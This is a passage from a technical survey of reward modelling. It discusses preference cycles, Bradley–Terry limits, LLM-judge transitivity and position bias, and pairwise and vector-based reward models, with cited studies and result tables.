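
That conclusion is too strong in this setting. When annotators draw their rankings this way, the probability that an annotator ranks one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so a scalar reward model can represent the population's pairwise preferences exactly. Cycles appear only because the number of annotators stays fixed as the number of responses grows, and the majority of that small panel differs from the majority of the population on some pairs.

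Suppose A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. Three annotators drawn at random will produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and 101 annotators almost never will. A reward model that disagreed with the three annotators would be right about everyone else. (With completely random rankings, adding annotators doesn't remove the cycles. But then every pair is an exact tie in the population, so there is no majority preference to capture.)

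The health example is a bigger problem for scalar models, because 300 annotators split evenly between the three criteria would produce the same cycle as three annotators. The theorem applies to such populations, but it can't show that they are common.

### Whether individual people are cyclic

Tversky's conclusion was accepted for decades before it was challenged, for a reason that bears directly on the health example. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an adviser who, three times a week, chooses between two places to meet a student. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking on any given day is consistent.

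The numbers are the same as in the health example, with days instead of annotators. An annotator who thinks mostly about accuracy on one occasion and warmth on another would produce them too.

If a person always has some consistent ranking, but not always the same one, the choice rates have to satisfy the triangle inequality:

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-P(A\succ C)\le 1$$

The health votes satisfy the inequality with equality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same test and notes that, with up to five options, satisfying every such inequality is also enough for a mixture of consistent rankings to exist. This test differs from checking whether the majority choices are transitive, and data can fail either one while passing the other.

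| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices transitive | Possible mixture of consistent rankings | Exact Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | Yes | No |

The second row contains the rates for D, E and F from the previous section, and the last is the health example.

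Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, some of which used options designed to provoke cycles. The student described above exceeds the limit: for the first, third and last gambles, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could strongly affect these proportions. Across the studies, significant violations occurred no more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals.

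Most later work also questions the evidence for intransitive preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of the gambling task and report that early ones supported Tversky, while more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, object to a brain-imaging study that classified people as intransitive using a numerical index that was not based on a model of choice.

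The dispute makes no difference for a scalar reward model, which can't fit the last row of the table whatever produced it. It matters more for designing an alternative. If the cycle comes from a mixture of rankings, a developer could give each ranking its own score, provided there is some way to tell which ranking applies. This wouldn't work for a person who follows Tversky's employer rule, because they have no underlying rankings to separate.

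### Human votes on model outputs

Gambles are very different from chatbot answers, and the usual preference data can't show how often people's judgements of responses form cycles. When one annotator ranks a set of responses, as in InstructGPT, the ranking can't contain a cycle. Cycles also can't appear when each response is compared only once, because every response in a cycle must be in at least two comparisons. A direct measurement would need the same people to compare every pair among several responses to the same prompt. Amidei proposes using comparisons among three responses to check annotators' consistency, but his paper is theoretical and reports no rates.

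*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human judgements of long answers to questions. It measures cycles in LLM judges' preferences but gives no corresponding figure for people.

The nearest evidence comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. Pooled over many users and prompts, these votes show cycles among chatbots rather than among responses to one prompt. In 33,000 of these conversations, covering 20 models, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found that gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm formed a cycle. In the same dataset, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that a majority preferred GPT-4 to each of the other models selected for the analysis. One option can beat all the others even if some of those others form a cycle, and Liu and colleagues construct an example of this with four responses.

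Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for subtler departures from the Bradley–Terry model in a larger set of Arena votes. In that model, the logarithms of the odds around any loop must add up to zero. Xing split the observed log odds into a part that differences between scores can explain and a leftover part that runs around loops. In the health example, each of the log odds is log 2, so they add up to 2.08 and belong entirely to the leftover part.

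After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The leftover part accounted for 4.2% of the total (measured by squared log odds, with more weight on pairs with more votes). Random variation alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and a share this large less than 1% of the time. So the departure from Bradley–Terry is probably real.

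The leftover is also tiny. Using scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. The health example loses 0.082 bits, about sixty times the corrected figure. A nonzero leftover doesn't imply that majority preferences form a cycle, since D, E and F have a nonzero leftover but no cycle.

Xing suggests that annotators' limited attention may be responsible. People may also split evenly on two responses because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. If annotators notice more in some comparisons than in others, the log odds can fail to add up even when everybody would agree after careful thought. Inattention alone can't reverse a majority in this model, so it can explain why the log odds don't add up, but not a full cycle. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits the theory, but Xing acknowledges that pooling different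 prompts and voters could produce the same pattern.

### How often LLM judges form cycles

Researchers have measured cycles far more often in LLM judges than in people, because they can ask a judge to compare every pair. Jahan and colleagues report transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three judges matched human preferences 68% to 69% of the time, even though Gemini's violation rate was about three times GPT-4o's. On two other preference datasets, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B.

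In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios of summaries were cyclic.

Much of the difference between these studies' rates probably comes from how they count cycles. Jahan and colleagues treat a trio as untestable if B beats both A and C, because those two results don't imply a winner between A and C. Cyclic trios are always testable, but a consistent trio is testable only if B ranks in the middle, which happens about a third of the time. Leaving out the untestable trios therefore makes cycles look more frequent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also starts from cases in which A beats B and B beats C. If both sets of rates leave out the untestable trios, they convert as follows.

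| Source | Judge | Reported rate | Share of all trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% | about 1.6% |
| | Llama-4 Scout | 12.2% | about 4.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | about 5.7% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | about 3.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

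By this estimate, the judges form cycles in about 1% to 6% of trios. A judge that picked at random would form cycles in 25% of trios, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. These judges are all much weaker than the best current models, whose rates could be quite different.

A low rate per trio can still affect many sets of responses. Eight summaries contain 56 trios, and between a third and a half of Gupta and Kumar's articles had at least one cycle for coherence. For fluency, one judge's preferences had cycles in two thirds of the articles. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each task, and found cycles in 64% of the sets for a coding benchmark and 38% for a mathematics one. If cycles fell independently, even a rate of 1% per trio would put at least one in 70% of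 ten-response sets.

Counting cycles can also exaggerate how far a judge is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that reversing a single pair in a ranking may create one cycle or a hundred, depending on how far apart the two items are. With eight summaries, reversing only the verdict between the best and the worst creates six cyclic trios. Even so, Mistral-Small-3.1 was cyclic on 17 of the 56 trios for one article, which is worse than picking at random.

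### Noise to remove or rankings to separate

Many researchers treat these cycles as mistakes. Hu and colleagues combine several judges' verdicts into one network, where each arrow runs from the preferred response to the other and is weighted by the size of the margin. They then remove arrows, with as little total weight as possible, until no cycles remain. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so they use an approximation. The final ranking depends on how many other responses can be reached from each response by following the arrows.

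They prove that this recovers the true ranking with high probability given enough judges. The proof assumes that a true ranking without cycles exists and that each judge reverses any given preference less than half the time. In the health example, all three arrows have equal weight, so the method would have to delete one arbitrarily, and two of the three annotators would have preferred another answer to the one ranked first.

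Removing cycles did help in their experiments, raising the average score from 54.9 to 56.1 when three small judges picked the best of ten answers on five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involve tasks such as coding and mathematics, where an answer can be plainly right or wrong and the idea of a true order makes sense. The score also rose on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 31.0 to 32.4.

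Gupta and Kumar tried a similar repair and found no consistent benefit. Compared with counting wins, removing cycles improved agreement with human rankings of eight summarisation systems for one judge, worsened it for another and made no difference for the other two. Each change involved only one of the 28 pairs of systems, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. They suggest that there was little to repair, because the cycles were concentrated in a few articles where the summaries differed only subtly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles are strongly associated with position effects, in which the verdict depends on which response the judge sees first. Both findings are consistent with many judge cycles being errors in comparisons between responses of similar quality.

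Some models can represent cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) adds a small number of loops to an ordinary ranking and uses the data to select which loops to include. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) instead proposes that a language model's choices mix several rankings, each consistent on its own.

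Chawla and colleagues studied the models' own choices, not their grading of other models' responses. Seven models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels. They then tested a consequence of having a single ranking plus random noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. The data violated this significantly in nearly every case, and continued to do so when the researchers held the wording and the order fixed. (Violations of this condition include cycles, but also cases like D, E and F, where the majority choices are transitive.)

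They next fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rate of random answers and its own scores, which give a ranking. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The number of rankings needed varied widely. For the runaway-car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while describing GPT-OSS 20B's took the equivalent of almost four.

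The mixture was also fitted to human choices in the same dilemmas, taken from the Moral Machine online experiment. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represents a preference for saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, represents a preference for saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the remaining 15% follows neither pattern. A single score per character would average these preferences together. Because the data pool many participants, the split could easily reflect differences between people rather than conflicting preferences within each person.

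But a mixture doesn't have to reflect different values. City populations have a correct order, yet the answers of four of the seven models took more than one ranking to describe. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two other components ranked it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. It differs from random noise around one ranking, but it isn't worth preserving in a training signal.

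The components are uncertain because the method can't distinguish a mixture from errors correlated across items, and Chawla and colleagues had no independent evidence that the rankings they found correspond to anything inside the models. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and one of the fits for the dilemmas came close to five.

Collecting more judgements of the same pairs can help to separate the two explanations. If there is one true ranking and each judgement is right more often than not, cycles disappear as independent votes accumulate. If several rankings are mixed together, as in the health example, more votes only make the cycle more certain. To decide whether those rankings are worth keeping, a developer would also need to find out what each one is based on, for example by asking annotators about accuracy, warmth and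 brevity separately.

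## Models that read two responses together

A joint model reads the prompt and two responses as one text and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Unlike a scalar model, it can represent cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and it can weigh accuracy against warmth differently from one pair to the next. But swapping the order of the responses may change which one it rates higher, a weakness scalar models don't have.

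### One probability for each pair

Let g(x, a, b) be the number that the network outputs after reading prompt x, response a and response b in that order. The model predicts

$$\Pr(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(g(x,a,b)\big)$$

and its loss over N judged pairs is

$$L(g)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(g(x_n,y_n^{+},y_n^{-})\big)$$

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the joint model's loss with the Bradley–Terry loss. The two differ only inside the logistic function, where Bradley–Terry has r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), the difference between two separately computed scores, and the joint model has a single number, g, that depends on both responses. A scalar model is the special case in which g is a difference of scores.

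For ten responses, a scalar model has nine free parameters, because it assigns ten scores and only their differences matter. A joint model can set a separate probability for each of the 45 pairs. Its log odds around a loop don't have to sum to zero, so in the health example it can assign a probability of two thirds to each of A over B, B over C and C over A. This gives a loss of 0.637, which no set of scores could achieve.

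A model that reads both responses can also use a criterion that depends on the pair. In Tversky's example, an employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ if the difference is large, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. No scalar model can follow this rule, because it scores each applicant separately and so cannot compute the difference. A joint model can compute the difference and apply the rule.

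A model that can represent a cycle won't necessarily learn one. Preference data typically contain each response in only one comparison, so the network would have to learn the pattern from similar responses to other prompts.

The output is still a single number and includes no criteria. In the health example, it would be 67% for all three pairs, although a different majority, using different criteria, decides each pair.

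### PairRM

PairRM is a well-known small joint model with 0.4 billion parameters. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced the design in *LLM-Blender*, under the name PairRanker, to pick the best of several language models' responses to a prompt. They argued that responses from good models often differ only subtly, and that even people find it hard to rate one without seeing another.

PairRanker joins the prompt and the two responses into one sequence, with a marker before each part. The network's attention layers let the representation of each response draw on the words of the other. A small final network turns the vectors at the markers into two scores, one per response, and the difference between them serves as g. Each score depends on both responses, so A may get a different score next to B than next to C.

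Choosing among more than two responses requires a rule for combining the pairwise results. The default rule compares every pair in both orders and adds up each response's margins over the others, which takes 110 calls for 11 responses. A faster rule compares the best response so far with each remaining response in turn, which takes ten comparisons.

The model can represent a cycle, but both rules lose it when they produce a single ranking. In the health example, each answer's win and loss cancel, so adding up margins gives a three-way tie. Under the rule that needs fewer comparisons, the answer compared last always wins.

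ChatGPT ranked responses from 11 language models to each of 5,000 test prompts. The responses PairRanker picked had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. Two rankers that score responses separately averaged 3.50 and 3.66, and always using the best single language model gave 3.90. However, ChatGPT's ranking was based on pairwise comparisons, which may have favoured a pairwise ranker.

The developers trained that first version on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, then switched to six datasets of human preferences for PairRM. LLM-Blender's model card, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, reports that PairRM agrees with the labels on 59.1% of one set of pairs, compared with 59.9% for UltraRM, a scalar model about thirty times larger, and 61.9% for GPT-4. Both responses must fit in PairRM's input, so it accepts at most 412 tokens of each, or roughly 300 words.

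### Judges that write their reasons first

A large language model can compare two responses without a special output layer. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) puts the prompt and two labelled responses into an instruction and fine-tunes the model to answer "A" or "B". If p_A and p_B are the probabilities the model gives to the two letters, the probability that response A is preferred is p_A / (p_A + p_B).

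Generative judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Ye and colleagues trained one called Con-J from ordinary preference pairs, with no human-written explanations. Before this training, the model wrote eight judgements for each pair. The researchers sorted these by whether the verdict matched the human label, then used DPO to make the matching judgements more probable and the others less so. If all eight verdicts agreed, the researchers got a contrasting judgement by telling the model which answer to favour.

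The written reasons name criteria, but they don't reliably show what decided the verdict. As training went on, GPT-4o rated Con-J's reasons as more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. In one case, Con-J chose the correct solution to an arithmetic problem, but its reasons discussed how simply each answer was expressed and didn't mention the other answer's calculation error. Ye and colleagues suspect this happens because the human labels cover only the verdict.

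Writing reasons seems to protect against bad data. In a test on maths problems, Ye and colleagues added an irrelevant feature, such as extra length, to the correct answers in the training data and to the wrong answers in the test data. Con-J did better than a scalar model. A version of Con-J without reasons did clearly worse than the full version once the feature was in more than a fifth of the training pairs for one type of bias, or a third for the other. On an unmodified test set, the reasons made no difference.

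### Comparisons with the same data and base model

Three studies trained scalar and joint models from the same base model on the same pairs. The third is *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024). Each figure is the percentage of test pairs on which the model picked the preferred response.

| Study | Test | Scalar | Joint, verdict only | Joint, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
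| Dong and colleagues | Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | |
| | Hard chat | 65.1 | 65.8 | |
| | Safety | 87.8 | 89.7 | |
| | Reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 | |
| Ye and colleagues | Creative writing | 69.4 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| | Maths | 84.8 | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| | Code | 69.4 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Mahan and colleagues | General instructions | 73–74 | 73–74 | 73.9 |
| | Maths, code and logic | about 94 | about 94 | 90.2 |

In eight of the nine tests, reading both responses together changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The exception was reasoning in Dong and colleagues' study, where accuracy rose by 8.3 points. Ye and colleagues found no such gain in maths, even though seeing two solutions side by side might make it easier to spot where they diverge. Dong and colleagues also trained their two models with different learning rates and batch sizes, which could have contributed to the gain.

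(These tests consist of separate pairs, so they can't show any benefit from representing cycles.)

Dong and colleagues used their scalar model when training a policy. Ranking many responses took less computation with it than with the pairwise model, and they could correct a bias towards long responses by subtracting a penalty from the score. They considered the two models comparable except on reasoning tasks.

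Written reasons helped more on unfamiliar material. Mahan and colleagues trained models on maths, code and logic, then tested them on the reasoning questions of a different benchmark. The scalar model did worse than guessing, the best verdict-only joint model reached 70.8%, and the judge that wrote reasons reached 87.2%. The verdict-only joint models also read both responses, so the judge's gain over them must come from the reasoning. Each of the judge's verdicts took a lot of compute because it was a majority vote over 32 samples.

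The stronger judges of 2025 learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a judge for correct verdicts on 22,000 artificial pairs in which one response was deliberately made worse. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored 72.9% on tasks where correctness could be checked, against 66.7% for a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from DeepSeek. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the scalar model led by 68.3% to 66.3%. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in size and training data, but it fits the idea that reasoning helps most when there is a right answer.

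### When the order changes the verdict

A scalar model ranks two responses the same way regardless of their order. A joint model may not, because g(x, a, b) and g(x, b, a) are outputs for two different texts, and nothing in the loss makes one the negative of the other.

The order of the two responses can greatly change a judge's score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8% on an instruction-following test with the responses in their original order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. The average of the two is 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Another judge's score, that of RM-R1-7B, changed by up to 11.9 points. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this bias is greatest when the responses are close in quality.

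The remedy that takes the least computation is to shuffle the order of the two responses during training, as Jiang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues did. This stops a model from learning that the first response usually wins, and adds no computation when the model is used. However, it doesn't ensure that the model will pick the same response from a given pair in both orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried stronger measures. They trained one judge on every pair in both orders, and rewarded another only when it was right in both. They also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when it scored the better response higher. The table gives percentages on a test of correctness. "Undecided" means that a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the order changed, or a pointwise judge gave equal scores. The last column gives the remaining percentage.

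| Judge | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 25.0 |
| 8B pairwise, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 36.8 |
| 70B pairwise, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 21.3 |

Training on both orders of the two responses hardly changed the number of reversals here. Rewarding consistency reduced reversals by about a fifth, but more than a quarter of verdicts still depended on the order.

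Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judges do better because they are right more often by this strict measure. But the measure counts undecided pairs as failures, and the pointwise judges are also wrong more often. If a coin toss settled the undecided pairs, the 8B pointwise judge would be right 58.5% of the time and the consistency-trained pairwise judge 58.3%. For the 70B judges, the figures would be 71.9% and 72.2%. So the two kinds of judge seem about equally good at telling responses apart, and the pointwise judges leave fewer pairs undecided.

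Two-way judging presents each pair in both orders, then averages the results or discards the pair if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls, so comparing eight responses with one another takes 56 instead of 28. Judging in only one order may harm models trained on the verdicts. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a judge of generated images saw each pair in only one order and chose the first image 62.5% of the time. An image generator trained on those verdicts scored 3.84 points lower than one trained with two-way judging. The paper checked for programming errors and found none, but it does not claim that the order bias caused the gap.

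A developer can also build the symmetry into the model by defining the probability as

$$\Pr(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(g(x,a,b)-g(x,b,a)\big)$$

Swapping a and b only flips the sign inside the logistic function, so the two probabilities always add up to 1, a property called antisymmetry. PairRanker's rule of adding up margins in both orders has the same effect. The formula removes order effects completely and still permits cycles, but the network has to run twice for each pair. If whichever response comes first wins by the same margin in both orders, the formula returns 50%, which doesn't show which one is better.

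Order can still affect the result when a judge scores responses one at a time, because the judge's prompt has an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score with a rubric and found that a seemingly cosmetic change in ordering could change which answer ranked first. This happened in 21% to 38% of cases even for the least biased judge.

### Responses that differ only in style

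The order of the two responses is easier to control than their content. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether judges are swayed by distractors, which are features unrelated to the criterion the judges are supposed to apply. The three distractors were an assertive tone, dense and complex language, and a flattering or very accommodating tone. The judges were four open models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion.

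The first experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them to add a distractor without breaking any instruction. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

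When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, they gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the two responses, they were allowed to declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of pairs, and they tended to favour the version with the distractor. Position bias doesn't explain this, because the researchers combined the verdicts from both orders.

The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with responses from six language models. The researchers recorded which response each judge preferred, had another model add a distractor to the losing response, and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the preference flipped, averaged over the four judges.

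| Distractor | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Complex language | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering tone | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judges weren't reliably more resistant. The pairwise rate rose from 32.8% for the small Llama model to 37.8% for the large one, but fell from 38.0% to 32.3% between the small and large Qwen models.

These flips may not all be mistakes. MT-Bench has no objective answer to which response is better, and some people might reasonably prefer a more confident or considerate version. A rewrite can also change a verdict for reasons unrelated to the distractor. The formatting experiment is stronger evidence, because a program had confirmed that the responses were equally good.

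Another test used the formatting prompts with responses of unequal quality, where the worse response broke one, two or all three instructions. When neither response had an assertive tone, judges generally identified the better one, both in pairwise comparison and when scoring each response separately. When only the worse response had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that response had broken one or two instructions, while accuracy from separate scores stayed about the same. In a further test, giving an assertive tone to the responses of the three lowest-ranked models on an MT-Bench leaderboard raised their rankings considerably under pairwise judging, and much less under separate scoring.

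Finally, they measured how often pairwise verdicts violated transitivity. The rate was 10.8% for Llama-3-8B, as already quoted, and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is roughly 2.7% of all trios by the earlier conversion. Judging on a single criterion, instruction following, lowered the rates to 8.5% and 6.0%.

### Differences that separate scores miss

Tied scores are reasonable when two responses are equally good, but they hide a difference when one is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score responses anywhere from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare responses directly, it almost always preferred one, and these comparisons recovered information that the coarse scores had lost. *Before the Action* (2026) found that scores also clustered near the top of a five-point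 scale, with 95% to 98% of scores in scientific subjects at 4 or above.

The clearest figures come from *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when a response makes appropriate use of what a chatbot knows about its user. Each of its 403 pairs matches a good response with one that contains a known error. When judges scored the responses separately, they ranked the good one higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and ranked the wrong one higher in only about 1%. When they compared the two directly, they were right 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would bring separate scoring to 81%, so comparison gained about 8 points by finding real differences, but it also made more outright errors.

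Detailed grading rubrics don't remove the advantage of judging responses in pairs. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural responses sound in 47 languages, gave its judges such rubrics, and pairwise judging still improved preference accuracy by as much as 18 points. *WebDevJudge* (2025) found that pairwise comparison had a consistent advantage in judging websites and that near-ties were a major source of error.

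Pairwise verdicts can also be more repeatable than separate scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated how reliably a single judge could rank AI systems if given unlimited test questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pairwise judging reached 0.986, while separate scoring reached between 0.600 and 0.798. Repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a judge that always favours an assertive tone would also be very repeatable.

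The two sets of results are compatible, because comparison magnifies whatever differs between the responses. In *PersEvalBench* the difference was an error that the judges were supposed to find, while in the formatting experiment it was only style. When responses differ little in any way, the judge's choice can be unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small GPT models gave responses nearly equal scores on average, yet still picked winners when comparing them, and often picked a different one when asked again.

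Repeating the question exposes that sort of arbitrary choice, and swapping the order exposes position bias. Neither check would reveal a preference for style. If someone rewrote health answer A to sound more confident, a judge might choose the new version for its tone every time, in either order.

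## Models that compare responses through vectors

A joint model has to process every pair of responses, so comparing ten responses with one another takes at least 45 calls. The General Preference Model, which Yifan Zhang, Ge Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, needs only ten calls and can still represent cycles. Its network processes each response separately, as a scalar reward model does, but outputs a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of one score. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

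### From two vectors to a probability

In the simplest version each vector has two numbers, so every response is a point in a plane. Suppose response i is at (a_i, b_i), which is a distance L_i from the origin at an angle θ_i, measured anticlockwise. The log odds that people prefer i to j are

$$s_{ij}=a_ib_j-b_ia_j=L_iL_j\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

and the probability is σ(s_ij). The formula is antisymmetric, so the order of the responses makes no difference.

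Response i beats j whenever j lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i. A series of such steps can go all the way round the origin and back to where it started, which is how the model represents a cycle. For the health answers, put A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, each at a squared distance of 0.80 from the origin. Then

$$s_{AB}=0.80\times\sin 120^\circ\approx 0.693\approx\log 2$$

which gives A over B the required probability of two thirds. The steps from B to C and from C to A are also 120°, so B over C and C over A get the same probability. The average loss is 0.637, the same as for the best joint model.

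Bradley–Terry is a special case. Give every response the same second number c, so that response i is at (r_i, c). The formula becomes

$$s_{ij}=r_ic-cr_j=c\,(r_i-r_j)$$

which is the Bradley–Terry rule when c = 1. The points now all lie on a horizontal line above the origin. No series of steps along that line can go round the origin, so there are no cycles.

(In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1. With two numbers per response, the points then lie on a circle, and the model can only approximate Bradley–Terry by crowding them into a short arc.)

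With longer vectors, the model applies the formula in each of several planes and adds up the results. A small network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and sets how much each plane counts, so the weights can differ between a medical question and a request for a poem.

### What the vectors can and can't represent

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any n responses, vectors of 2n numbers can exactly reproduce any table of pairwise log odds, including tables with cyclic preferences. The vectors in their proof work like a lookup table, in which half of each vector identifies the response and the other half stores its log odds against all the others.

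The theorem therefore doesn't cover short vectors, and the experiments used vectors of two to eight numbers. For ten responses, a model with vectors of two numbers has 17 free parameters, compared with nine for a scalar model and 45 for a joint model. Vectors of eight numbers give 44, and vectors of ten give all 45.

Encoding each response separately saves computation, but it means the network never processes two responses together. Each vector therefore has to contain whatever might matter in a comparison with any other response.

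Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes may come to represent helpfulness, correctness or style. Training doesn't require this, because the labels show only which response won. Rotating all three health answers by the same angle changes both coordinates of every answer but not the probabilities, so the data can't determine which direction, if any, stands for accuracy. The example also uses only two numbers per answer to fit votes based on three criteria. Zhang and colleagues compare the model's accuracy with and without the gate, but this doesn't test whether any plane follows a criterion a person could name.

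### Artificial cycles

To test the model on cycles, the researchers built some from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which, for example, the first beats the second on honesty, the second beats the third on helpfulness, and the third beats the first on another criterion. In each pair, they labelled the response that was ahead on the chosen criterion as the winner, but didn't tell the model which criterion they had used.

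This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. The General Preference Model scored 100% on all of them, while Bradley–Terry scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

Any ranking of three responses in a preference cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so a scalar model's accuracy can't exceed 66.7%. Bradley–Terry came within about five points of that limit on three of the four datasets. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes these results as similar to random guessing, but they should be compared with the limit.

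The perfect scores show that the model can store cycles, as the formula implies, but not that it can recognise a cycle among responses that were not in its training data. The researchers trained the two-billion-parameter model for 50 passes over a few hundred instances and tested it on the same dataset, though they say the comparison pairs were different.

They also give examples meant to show that cycles occur in UltraFeedback even when the criterion stays the same. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi, and the researchers explain why some evaluators might prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. They cite no votes, and the ratings don't support a cycle. The responses score 14, 13 and 17 out of 20, and the third wins on more criteria than it loses against each of the others.

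### Ordinary preference pairs

The researchers next trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better. With a two-billion-parameter base model, the vector model's best average was 82.29%, against 74.85% for Bradley–Terry. With an eight-billion-parameter base model, it was 91.90%, against 90.56%.

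The lead of more than 7 points shrank when *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained both models again with nearly the same recipe. The table shows the best vector model from each study.

| Base model | Study | Bradley–Terry | Vector model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
| 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
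| 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

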